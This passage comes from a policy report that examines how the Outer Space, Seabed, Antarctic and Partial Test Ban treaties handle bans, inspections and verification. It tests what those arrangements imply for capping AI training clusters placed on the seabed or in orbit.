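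The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the resolution insufficient. According to the Arms Control Association, he accused its sponsors of using it to "camouflage their lack of interest" in a space free of all weapons. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that was following the rules would vote against it.

Russia's explanation has some support, since Russia did propose a broader ban. Kuramitsu (2024), in *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*, reports that Russia tried again with its own resolution on May 20 and lost by the same count. But wanting a broader ban is a weak reason to block a text that restates a narrower one. The veto is some evidence that the satellite exists, but not proof.

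The veto also left Russia's obligations unchanged, because Article IV binds the parties with or without a resolution. But the draft would have added to the treaty. Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024), an Associated Press report, says that the draft also called on states not to develop such weapons and to agree on the need to verify compliance. This would have been a first step toward inspections, though it would not have created any.

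Another Russian satellite, Cosmos 2553, shows how much outsiders can learn without inspections. Russia launched it in February 2022 and says it does scientific research. The Jerusalem Post's *Cosmic malfunction* reports that two private companies, LeoLabs and Slingshot Aerospace, tracked it by radar and telescope. They found that it flew at about 2,000 kilometers, in a zone of intense radiation that most operators avoid. Its brightness also varied, so they concluded that it was probably tumbling, though it may have stabilized since.

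The satellite's purpose is still in dispute. US officials say it tests technology for the nuclear weapon but is not a weapon itself. German security sources now think it tested how radiation from a nuclear explosion would affect satellites. Its unusual orbit fits both accounts, but also Russia's claim that it studies radiation.

The allegation became more specific in 2026. According to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in a report that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. On November 23, three German media outlets reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite that year. The services say Russia assembled the satellite, called Sputnik-S, several years ago and keeps it in the Moscow region, according to The Straits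 Times' *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite*. The Vanguard USA's *German Media* (2026) adds that warnings from early November gave a 60-day launch window and that the German outlets did not name their sources.

Russia denies all of this. IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Threaten Gps* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the German story for relying on unidentified sources and containing too many qualifications. RT's *МИД* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that on December 4 the Foreign Ministry called the claims a distraction from American plans in space. UNN's *Russia may deploy nuclear weapons in space* (2026) notes that the intelligence concerns Russia's readiness to launch and that nobody has confirmed a decision or a date.

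If Russia did launch the satellite, the treaty would give other states no right to find out what was on board. They would have to rely on Russia's word or on intelligence that the states holding it may be unwilling to publish. A dispute over a computing satellite would probably raise the same problem and might be harder to settle. A warhead has to be on board at launch, but an operator can switch a computing cluster from answering queries to training a model at any time.

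### Whether an AI cluster could be a weapon of mass destruction

Article IV bans "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" from orbit but does not define them. If a dangerous AI cluster counted as one, the treaty would already forbid it there, and states would not need to negotiate a new rule.

The usual definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to separate the conventional weapons it was responsible for from all others. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the definition, which covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons listed.

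The case for including AI rests on that last clause. The Commission expected inventions that it could not yet describe and chose to classify them by their effect. A 1985 master's thesis on the Outer Space Treaty, quoted in the word history *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, argues that the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" can change and should depend on a weapon's effect and destructiveness. If MIRI is right that a superintelligence could end human life, its effect could exceed that of any atomic bomb.

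But the definition requires a weapon as well as a destructive effect. A cluster that trains language models is general-purpose equipment, much like a laboratory that could grow a deadly pathogen but makes vaccines. MIRI also mainly fears that developers would lose control of a system they had built for other purposes, which would be more like a catastrophic accident than an attack. The argument would be stronger for a cluster that a state built to run cyberattacks that could kill vast numbers of people. Even then, lawyers would have to decide whether the weapon was the satellite or the software, which could run just as well on the ground.

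The Commission also had a broader option than the 1948 definition, which covers only weapons. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reports that an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed to cover "any instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague or an earthquake. An AI cluster might meet that description without being a weapon.

Arthur Goldberg, who led the treaty negotiations for the United States, told the Senate in 1967 that "weapons of mass destruction" meant weapons with a capacity for annihilation comparable to that of nuclear weapons, such as biological weapons, and did not include conventional weapons. His definition could cover weapons invented later but not other technologies, and the negotiators did not have anything like computing in mind.

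Governments have not treated the clause on future weapons as taking effect automatically. When the Soviet Union proposed a general treaty against new weapons of mass destruction in 1975, Western governments preferred a separate agreement for each new weapon once it could be identified. A state that called an AI cluster a weapon of mass destruction would therefore need other parties to the treaty to agree. The United States would have strong reason to refuse, because it has just licensed a million data center satellites.

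The parties could instead amend Article IV to cover AI clusters explicitly. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that accept it. The United States and China could each decline to accept it, just as they could decline to join a new treaty.

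## The Seabed Treaty's ban and its right to observe

Like the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Arms Control Treaty bans nuclear weapons from a place where no state had yet put any, in this case the ocean floor. It also includes a procedure for checking a suspicious installation, which the Outer Space Treaty lacks for objects in orbit. Any party may observe what another is doing on the seabed, and a party with doubts can start consultations that may lead to an inspection.

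### What Article I forbids, and where

In Article I of the treaty (NTI, *Seabed Treaty Text*, 1971), the parties agree not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor, or facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". An empty missile silo on the seabed would therefore violate the treaty, even though the Outer Space Treaty would allow an empty launcher in orbit. Neither treaty defines weapons of mass destruction. The parties also promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" any state to do what Article I forbids, which the Outer Space Treaty does not require.

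The ban applies in full beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast. Within that distance, it binds every state except the coastal state, but it does not cover the seabed under the coastal state's territorial waters. During negotiations, the United States and some other countries claimed only three miles of territorial waters. Poland's delegate pointed out that an early draft might let a foreign power put nuclear weapons between three and 12 miles off their coasts, and the final wording rules this out. A coastal state can also host an ally's weapons on the seabed under its territorial waters. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), which explained the first American draft to allies, mentions this as an option for NATO.

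The ban does not cover submarines. The American delegate, James Leonard, told the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1969 that a submarine counts as a ship even when it is anchored or resting on the bottom. The treaty also does not cover conventional weapons, the listening devices that navies fix to the seabed, or research and commercial facilities not designed for the forbidden weapons. But Leonard said that a launcher designed for nuclear missiles is illegal even if it can also fire conventional ones.

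### How two drafts became one treaty

Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, put the seabed on the UN's agenda in August 1967, when advances in oceanography were raising hopes of mining it and fears that countries would build missile bases there. The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva on March 18, 1969, and the United States presented its own on May 22. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how much the two drafts differed.

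| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All military uses | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them |
| Where the full ban starts | 12 miles from the coast | 3 miles | 12 miles |
| How parties check | Inspection of all installations, on a basis of reciprocity | Observation | Observation, consultation and, usually by agreement, inspection |

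The Soviet draft would have banned the seabed listening systems that the American navy used to track submarines. The United States considered these systems essential to its defense. It also argued that nobody could verify a ban on every kind of weapon.

The dispute over whether the limit should be three miles or 12 had more to do with shipping than with weapons. In separate talks, the United States was prepared to accept 12-mile territorial waters, but only in return for passage through straits. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, a White House staff paper, explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that using 12 miles in the seabed treaty would harm those talks.

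The Soviet Union wanted stronger inspection rights than the United States did, and its draft borrowed the Outer Space Treaty's inspection rule for the Moon. The United States replied that the seabed, unlike the Moon, was subject to many national claims and to growing commercial and scientific use. Entering an installation would also be dangerous at great depth and pressure, and the State Department expected that inspectors might need equipment built for that particular installation.

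The Joint Chiefs opposed a right of inspection because the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviet Union had "little or nothing" there to inspect. Ware (1969) passed on their reasoning to the defense secretary in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. The Joint Chiefs argued that such a right would not help anyone find hidden weapons, but could put the United States under pressure to reveal its own devices. Ware acknowledged that this reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. Keeny and Halperin pointed out that the United States could end up asking for less inspection than the Soviet Union would accept.

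The Soviet Union moved first, offering on August 19, 1969, to ban only weapons of mass destruction, but it kept the 12-mile line. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969), Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, urged Washington to accept 12 miles, which most allies preferred. He noted that the Soviet Union wanted "verification" instead of the American "observation", but had conceded that other states would have no access to seabed facilities. It also wanted to delete "fixed", a word that would have exempted nuclear-armed vehicles that crawl along the bottom. The final treaty omits the word.

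The two governments submitted a joint draft on October 7. Leonard explained that states could approach an installation under the freedom of the high seas, but could not enter it or open its equipment. He thought entry was dangerous, and also unnecessary because a seabed base of any military value would require conspicuous construction and its design would be easy to recognize.

American officials had been less confident in private. According to a memorandum enclosed with *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (Nitze, 1968), the agencies agreed that they could almost certainly detect large-scale construction on the seabed, but that finding out exactly what someone was building was "a difficult problem". They also thought they were unlikely to detect small deployments of some types of weapons.

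Smaller states wanted stronger verification than the joint draft offered. India's delegate asked how a right to verify could work if a nuclear power could keep its activities secret and its installations closed. Canada proposed a longer procedure, with inspection as a last resort, outside help for states that lacked the technology, and an appeal to the Security Council. The superpowers adopted most of Canada's proposal in April 1970, but an identified owner could still refuse an inspection.

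The UN General Assembly approved the text on December 7, 1970, by 104 votes to two. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The treaty opened for signature on February 11, 1971, and entered into force on May 18, 1972. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* reports 87 parties.

### Article III, step by step

The procedure applies to the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone. When a party knows whose installation it is looking at, it can take five steps:

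1. It observes the other state's activities without interfering with them.
2. If it still has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, the two states must consult to remove them.
3. If the doubts persist, it notifies all the other parties.
4. The parties concerned then cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which can include an inspection. States in the region, and any other party that asks, may take part. The party that started the process sends everyone a report.
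5. If a serious question remains, it may refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

The first step, observation, added little to what states could already do. The Joint Chiefs noted in 1969 that international law already allowed states to photograph and X-ray objects on the seabed and measure their emissions, but not to dismantle them.

The fourth step is the weakest because the suspected state has to agree to the inspection. That state must cooperate in some way, but the treaty does not specify what happens if it rejects every proposal. None of the steps has a deadline, so a state could consult for months while it removed the evidence.

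The last resort, referral to the Security Council, is also uncertain. The Council has broad powers, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, as Russia did in 2024 over nuclear weapons in orbit. The referral clause reassured smaller states that they could take a complaint beyond the superpowers, although Canada's delegate acknowledged that they arguably already had this right under the UN Charter.

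A separate rule applies when nobody can tell who owns an installation by looking at it. The state that finds it must notify the parties in the region and any other party, and ask whether it is theirs. If a party turns out to be responsible, the two must consult under the usual procedure. If the inquiries fail, the finder "may" inspect the installation after inviting states in the region and any other interested party to join. This is the treaty's strongest power, since it does not depend on the owner's consent. It also discourages states from leaving installations unmarked, because an owner who stays silent can no longer refuse an inspection.

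Few countries in 1971 could explore the deep seabed, so Article III lets a party verify with "the full or partial assistance" of another party or through UN procedures. However, nobody is required to help. A small state that suspected one superpower would probably have had to ask the other, which could have declined or attached conditions.

Every check must respect the freedom of the high seas and the rights of coastal states over their continental shelves. Canada and India insisted on these rights. At the first review conference in 1977, India went further, claiming that a coastal state could inspect, remove or destroy any device another country had put on its shelf.

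### The record of the procedure

The parties have reviewed the treaty three times. At the 1977 conference in Geneva, they noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed to use the procedure beyond observation. Navies may have observed each other's seabed activities many times without reporting it.

The Soviet delegate took the absence of complaints as proof that all parties had complied. The American delegate knew of no violation, but said that the procedure's effectiveness was untested because nobody had invoked it. His caution was justified, since the Netherlands observed at the same conference that most countries could not detect a violation themselves and depended on the great powers for information.

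Japan proposed a committee of experts to establish the facts before a dispute went to the Security Council. The conference did not create one, but declared that interested parties could already agree to consult experts. Canada supported the idea but doubted that anyone would ever need the seabed procedure. It warned that Article III should not serve as a precedent for agreements of a different character, which would need better procedures. An agreement limiting AI computing would surely fall into that category.

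FAS reports that the second conference, in September 1983, called the treaty important and effective, and that the third, in September 1989, confirmed the earlier results. The FAS account mentions no complaint under Article III. The parties agreed in 1989 not to meet again before 1996. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, found in 1992 that a fourth review was unnecessary.

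### Whether the ban was worth having

The obvious criticism of the treaty is that it banned weapons nobody wanted to build. According to their June 1968 memorandum, the agencies agreed that the proposed ban would cover no American weapon in service or planned, and that most fixed seabed weapons would cost more than submarines or land-based missiles. In March 1969, Smith told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item at Geneva that "appears to be negotiable" (Smith 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). By September he was warning that the conference needed a success to keep its standing. These were reasons to choose a subject on which agreement would be easy, regardless of its military importance.

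Still, in May 1968, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described several concepts for seabed weapons under consideration, including missile tunnels and a vehicle that would crawl along the bottom. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* shows that none was in the Pentagon's five-year program, but Wheeler thought the ocean floor could become a desirable place for American weapons within 20 years. The Joint Chiefs opposed the treaty partly because they wanted to keep that option.

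Supporters replied that an early ban is easier to agree on. William Foster, Smith's predecessor, told the same meeting that "non-armament" was usually much easier to achieve than disarmament. The State Department wrote to US allies in 1969 that agreement might be impossible once deployments had started. In 1977, the British delegate credited the treaty with keeping nuclear missiles off the ocean floor. He said governments had negotiated it when the danger was clear enough to define but the weapons did not yet exist.

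The reply does more to explain why the treaty was possible than to show that it worked. Submarines could hide and move, so the superpowers had good reason to prefer them to weapons fixed to the seabed, even without a ban. The treaty probably made it harder for them to change their minds later, but the absence of nuclear weapons on the seabed is weak evidence that it prevented anything.

Computing on the seabed is also at an early stage, with a few small facilities near the coast. Governments and companies would therefore give up little today if large clusters were banned further out. But the analogy is limited, because the Seabed Treaty left each superpower free to put the same warheads on submarines. A training cap would restrict training itself, on land as well as at sea, so it would require a much larger sacrifice.

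### An unmarked cluster 300 miles offshore

Suppose a treaty party's survey ship finds a row of unmarked, sealed steel vessels on the seabed, 300 nautical miles from the nearest coast. The crew cannot trace the buried cable that leads away from them. The vessels contain 1,000 H100 chips. How the treaty would apply to them has to be inferred from its wording.

The site is well beyond the 12-mile zone, and the water above it is high seas, although a state may still have continental shelf rights there. Observing the site would be legal. The crew could film the vessels, measure the temperature of the water around them and wait for a maintenance ship, but they couldn't learn from any of this what the chips were computing.

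The ship's government does not know who owns the vessels and might reasonably suspect a weapons installation, so it notifies the other parties and asks whether the vessels are theirs. If a party replies that the vessels are its data center, the two governments must consult, and the owner can refuse an inspection. If nobody replies, the ship's government may inspect the vessels.

Article III does not specify what an inspection may involve. Inspectors would have to lift the sealed vessels before opening them, which would interrupt any computing under way. The treaty forbids verification that interferes with other parties' activities, so if the silent owner later proved to be a party, it could argue that the inspectors had broken this rule.

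If the inspectors find the chips, the procedure cannot continue, because each step after observation depends on doubt about whether someone has broken Article I. Computers are neither weapons nor, in this case, equipment designed to store, test or use them, so the discovery removes the doubt. The treaty gives the government no right to seize the chips, switch them off or demand records of what they computed. A government that knew from the start that the vessels held only AI chips could not honestly begin the procedure. It could still ask the Security Council to treat the cluster as a threat to peace, but under the UN Charter rather than the treaty.

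Even if the treaty covered AI, its inquiries could take too long. A cluster of this size would exceed the MIRI draft agreement's cap in 12 days, so the owner could finish the banned run and copy the model before the other parties had answered the first inquiry.

Negotiators could adapt Article I to forbid facilities "specifically designed" for training runs above the cap. That test suits a missile silo, whose hatch and launching equipment have an obvious purpose, but it fits AI chips poorly because an operator can switch the same chips between training, answering queries and scientific simulations. Very fast links among all the chips would suggest training, but an owner could claim to need them for running large models. Leonard's rule for launchers with two uses would not resolve this, since someone would still have to show that the builder designed the facility for the forbidden use.

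A limit on capacity, like the MIRI draft's threshold for covered chip clusters, would avoid the argument about purpose. But inspectors would have to count the chips or measure their capacity in some other way, which they cannot do with cameras outside a sealed vessel. They would need to get inside, and under Article III an owner that identifies itself can keep them out.

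## The Antarctic Treaty's inspections

Since 1961, the Antarctic Treaty has let its voting members send inspectors into any station on the continent at any time, whether or not they suspect a violation. Unlike the Seabed Treaty, it gives no owner the right to turn inspectors away.

### The bargain behind open access

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty on December 1, 1959. It covers everything south of 60 degrees south, including the sea and the ice. Article I reserves the area for peaceful purposes and forbids "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, maneuvers and weapons tests. Military personnel and equipment may still support research. Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, but allows nuclear power.

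Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to. Under Article IV, no party gives up its position, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim, and no state may make a new claim.

*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a CSIS paper by William Muntean, the State Department's former senior adviser on Antarctica, explains that these articles depend on each other. The claimants could no longer control what others did on the land they claimed, so they insisted that nobody could use it to threaten them. Freezing the claims also weakened the usual objection to foreign inspectors, that a facility stands on its owner's territory.

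The American government wanted the inspections partly as practice. Herman Phleger, its lead negotiator, told the Senate that they would provide experience for later agreements on nuclear testing and disarmament, which the Soviet Union was then refusing. The Soviet Union opposed inspections of its facilities elsewhere, but a visit to an Antarctic station revealed nothing about its bases at home. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, credit this precedent with preparing the way for inspections in later treaties, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. That influence is hard to prove because the Soviet Union took another 28 years to accept inspectors at its missile bases, and much else changed in that time.

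### What observers may do

Article VII gives the right of inspection to the consultative parties, the states that may vote because they do substantial research in Antarctica. Of the treaty's 58 parties, 29 have this status, according to Walters (2026) in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* says any party may inspect, which is too broad.

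Each consultative party chooses its own observers and tells the other parties their names. It can inspect without evidence of a violation or anyone's approval. Under the MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection.

The treaty's central inspection rule is that all areas, stations, installations and equipment in Antarctica "shall be open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). Ships and aircraft are open to inspection only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, so observers have no right to board a ship that is passing through. Observers may also inspect any area from the air at any time, as Australia did in 2011 at Leningradskaya, a Russian station that had closed as a year-round base 20 years earlier.

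Article VII also requires every party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Observers can then compare what they find with what the state declared.

Under Article VIII, observers doing their job in Antarctica are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country. Otherwise, a country claiming territory there could arrest an observer under its own law, which would obstruct the inspection and assert the disputed claim.

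### One inspection from start to finish

The American inspection of February 2020, which Muntean led, shows how the right works. In December 2019, the United States sent the other parties the names of its observers and the agencies they worked for, but did not say where they would go. The team included security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, along with specialists in polar science and the environment. They prepared by reading public information and what each country had reported to the treaty's online database.

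The team told its hosts that it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first station. The treaty does not require notice, but giving it reduces disruption and the risk of an accident on the way. The team did not inform New Zealand, which claims that part of Antarctica, and so made the point that a territorial claim cannot delay an inspection.

The observers visited five sites around the Ross Sea: South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building nearby, a protected natural area, and a Chinese station under construction on Inexpressible Island. They had full access to every station. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, whom Article I allows to support science or other peaceful work.

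The report found no violation of the rule on peaceful use. The main concern was that an emergency at one of the stations could divert staff and supplies from the large American base at McMurdo, so the report encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its neighbors. It also urged China to submit the station's final environmental evaluation, which China did in October 2021. The United States published the report and had planned to present it at the parties' annual meeting in Helsinki in May 2020, according to HSToday. The next meeting took place in Paris in June 2021.

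An Australian team had inspected the same Chinese site on January 5, 2020, a month before the Americans. The team's tour of six stations ended on February 2 and depended on other countries' help. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports that Italy supported the team at the Italian station and that the Russian program hosted it at Molodezhnaya, which the team was inspecting. According to the division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast*, the governments concerned could comment on the report before Australia sent it to all the parties.

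### How many inspections, and by whom

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. CSIS counts 60 inspections up to February 2020, using the treaty secretariat's records. Australia inspected two French-run stations and a French supply ship in December 2023, and the United States inspected four countries' stations in January 2026. This brings the total to at least 62, or about one a year.

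Published counts differ, mostly because they count different things:

- Lowy Institute researchers count 11 inspections in the 2019–20 season, while CSIS counts two. The 11 are evidently sites, six on the Australian tour and five on the American one.
- The Australian Antarctic Division lists 12 Australian inspections since 1963, but its own account of the 2020 tour calls that one the tenth. The tour of 2023 would then be the eleventh. The remaining difference probably comes from 2005, when Australia took part in two separate inspections.
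- CSIS credits the United States with 17 inspections by early 2024, while the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives 15. They may treat the two joint inspections with Russia in 2012 differently, but neither explains its method.
- The Antarctic summer runs across New Year, so one inspection can appear under two dates. The second joint inspection with Russia took place in December 2012, but a table prepared for the parties lists it under 2013.

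By 2015, 23 countries had taken part in at least one inspection, according to NTI. A few countries have done most of the inspecting. The United States has carried out the most inspections, and the United Kingdom has visited the most sites, 138 in eight inspections. China has carried out two inspections, in 1990 and 2015. Russia has also carried out two, both jointly with the United States. The US State Department (2012) described the first of these as the first joint inspection by either country.

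Claimant states mostly inspect the areas they claim. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else, and only two of the eight British inspections went outside the British claim. This leaves some regions with far fewer visits than others.

The best list of uninspected facilities is in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), which the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States submitted to the other parties. It marks about 30 facilities as never inspected. That figure overstates the gap in inspections, because many of the facilities are small summer camps and some have been out of use for years. It is also out of date, because it builds on a 2012 list. Russia's Progress station was the only uninspected facility that operated all year.

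American observers inspected Russia's Progress station in January 2026. TASS's *Инспекция из США* (2026), citing the Russian polar institute, reports that five of them arrived by helicopter from an Australian station and stayed more than three hours. They saw laboratories, the radio room, living quarters, and the power, water and waste systems, and asked about the tractor convoys that supply Vostok, another Russian station far inland. The institute said the visit confirmed Russia's compliance, but this was the host's own assessment. The team then flew to India's Bharati station. Muntean's *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) reports that the team also inspected Chinese and Australian stations in the area, and that the trip was the first American inspection since 2020. Neither the American nor the Australian record lists an inspection in 2024 or 2025.

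### From weapons to wastewater

*Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*, says the negotiators of 1959 mainly wanted to stop the superpowers from militarizing their stations, especially with ballistic missiles. The American and Australian inspection teams found no breach of the military ban in 2020. This is good evidence that the stations they visited were not missile bases, since nobody could build or remove one in 36 hours. It is weaker evidence about small equipment, which staff could hide before the inspectors arrived.

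The focus of inspections shifted after 1991, when the parties agreed on an environmental protocol that bans mining and lets observers check stations' environmental practices. The editorial describes a review of ten years of inspection reports, which covered more than 50 stations. Its recommendations concerned matters such as fire alarms, sewage, and sharing power and internet connections.

The parties adopted almost none of them. Some governments objected that having to report back on an inspector's advice would infringe their sovereignty. The parties could agree on little more than a better archive of inspection reports. The editorial criticized this as a waste of expensive inspections.

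Argentina, Spain and the United States have argued that an inspector's recommendation is only one country's opinion, and that the station's operators may know better. Norway sensibly suggested requiring a formal follow-up when inspectors find a breach of the treaty, but treating their other advice more lightly. France and the United Kingdom proposed inviting inspected states to report back after two or three years. Outsiders can exert little pressure because the parties discuss inspection reports at meetings closed to the press.

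If inspectors found a serious breach, no international body could order the state to stop. The parties would have to negotiate, or agree to take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

### Cost and equipment with two uses

Inspections are expensive because they need ships, aircraft and good weather. Press and McGee say these difficulties are why many facilities are rarely or never inspected. They recommend more aerial inspections, which could also help countries without their own ships. Countries can also share costs through joint missions, as the United Kingdom did in seven of its eight inspections, or inspect stations near their own. Aerial inspections are the weakest of these options for checking compliance, since observers can see new buildings but not what is inside them.

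Advance notice should make up for infrequent inspections, but many states fail to give it. CSIS reports that only ten of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it.

The hardest criticism to answer concerns equipment with both civilian and military uses. A satellite ground station can receive weather images or military ones through the same antenna. The treaty does not ban such an antenna, so any violation would lie in how the station uses it, and an inspector cannot tell from the antenna's appearance whose data it has received.

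American politicians have made this complaint more openly in recent years. Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate's foreign relations committee, said in February 2026 that Russia and China had long been suspected of military and intelligence work under the guise of research. Daily Maverick's *US Senate chair* (2026) reports that Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic law, called the evidence for this "weak". Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the Trump administration believes China has undeclared military personnel at bases in Antarctica, but he offered no evidence. The lack of proof could mean that no such activity is taking place, or that inspections are poor at detecting it.

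Muntean argues that inspections deter violations. CSIS recommends more frequent visits and more detailed reporting on telescopes and satellite equipment. Other states would then learn more about what equipment is in Antarctica, but not how its owner uses it when inspectors are absent. More detailed reporting would also require states to fill in forms that many now leave blank.

The ban on mining has the same weakness because it exempts scientific research. Russia has surveyed the Antarctic seabed for oil and gas from ships that pass through Cape Town. Hemmings considers this prospecting, which the environmental protocol forbids, but a survey with the same instruments would be legal if its purpose were purely scientific. Inspectors could not determine a survey's purpose by looking at the ship, and Article VII gives them no right to board it while it is surveying.

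### Testing the conditions on an AI cluster

The treaty's parties could tolerate open access in Antarctica because it had few facilities, little of the work was secret, and inspectors could reach a site and recognize a serious violation by sight. They have never had to consider computing, so applying these conditions to a commercial AI cluster is an inference.

Thirty nations operate 76 stations in Antarctica, and 40 of those are open all year. Probably no more than a handful of covered chip clusters exist on the high seas or in orbit today. Inspectors could cope with that number, but not with the million satellites that SpaceX plans to launch. They might instead check a sample at the factory, since the satellites would be mass-produced. On land, commercial clusters above 16 H100-equivalents are far too numerous for a system that carries out about one mission a year.

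Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Antarctic scientists expect to publish their work, and Article III of the treaty calls for states to exchange their results. An AI company's training methods and finished models are among its most valuable secrets, and its machines may also hold customers' data. The American military opposed inspections on the seabed because the United States had the most equipment there and would therefore reveal the most. American AI companies could make the same argument.

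A model is a set of files, so an inspector with access to the machines might be able to copy it. The immunity in Article VIII would make this risk worse, because only the inspector's own government could prosecute the theft, and that government might have ordered it. An AI agreement could reduce the danger by letting inspectors count chips and examine cables without giving them access to any files, but they would then learn little about what the chips had been computing.

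Distance alone would not rule out inspections at sea. Antarctic stations are also remote, and observers have taken weeks to visit a few of them. The MIRI draft gives access within 12 hours as an example, which is much stricter than anything in the Antarctic Treaty. Inspectors could eventually reach a Panthalassa vessel in mid-ocean by ship if the operator had to report the vessel's position, but they could not reach a satellite however long they had.

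Once aboard, inspectors could recognize racks of AI chips and estimate their capacity. They could therefore enforce a placement ban on large clusters, because the presence of the hardware would itself be the violation. Enforcing a cap on training would require technical checks on the workload, since the same chips look identical whether they are training a model or answering queries. Inspections as rare as Antarctica's would also be too slow, because a station there may wait decades for a visit and a large cluster could finish a banned run within days. Giving 36 hours' notice is harmless when inspectors are looking for a missile base, but it would give a cluster's operator time to stop a run and erase the evidence.

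The rule on ships and aircraft may be the easiest part to adapt, because it opens them to inspection where they load and unload. For computing, that would be the port where a vessel takes on its chips and the site where a rocket takes on its satellites. But ports and launch sites are on national territory, so governments would have to accept foreign inspectors at home, which the Antarctic Treaty does not require.

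## Treaties that ban an activity wherever it happens

The placement bans in the three commons treaties allow a state to keep at home what it may not take to the commons. A cap on AI training would instead ban an activity wherever it happens, so a training run above the limit would be as illegal in Texas as on a ship or a satellite.

Because of this difference, the three treaties are weak evidence that states would accept a cap on AI computing. Their parties gave up little, since they hardly needed the places they closed to weapons. A cap would require its main sacrifice on land, where companies do nearly all their computing. At sea and in orbit, it would only have to stop developers from continuing what had become illegal at home. But states that had already accepted a cap on land would presumably give up little more by extending it to the commons.

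### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

A closer model is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It forbids states to explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, but does not restrict where they keep them. The ban applies in a party's own airspace as well as in the open ocean.

Article I commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" such explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" (FCDO 1964). A government must therefore refrain from testing, make testing illegal for everyone else, and stop anyone who tries. The ban covers any nuclear explosion, including one for a peaceful purpose such as digging a canal. A FLOP limit would also apply whatever the developer's purpose, since it counts operations.

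The article expressly names outer space and the high seas. No state has jurisdiction over the high seas, but the phrase "jurisdiction or control" can still apply there. A state has jurisdiction over its own ships, and "control" extends the duty to places that it runs without having legal authority over them.

A state that drops a bomb into the middle of an ocean could still argue that it has not broken the ban, because it neither governs nor controls the place where the bomb explodes. A second paragraph, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), rules out this argument by forbidding parties to take part "in any way" in such an explosion "anywhere". A party that lent ships or instruments to another country's test would also break this rule.

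Both paragraphs bind governments, and the treaty has no rule on what private citizens do abroad. That gap hardly mattered in 1963 because no private citizen had a nuclear bomb, but the same gap in an AI treaty would matter because companies own most of the large clusters.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Parties may test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves their territory. Scher and colleagues attribute this exception to the difficulty of detecting such tests. Seismometers could record the shock, but in 1963 they could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted up to seven on-site inspections of suspicious events a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. They left the dispute unresolved and banned the tests they could detect from a distance.

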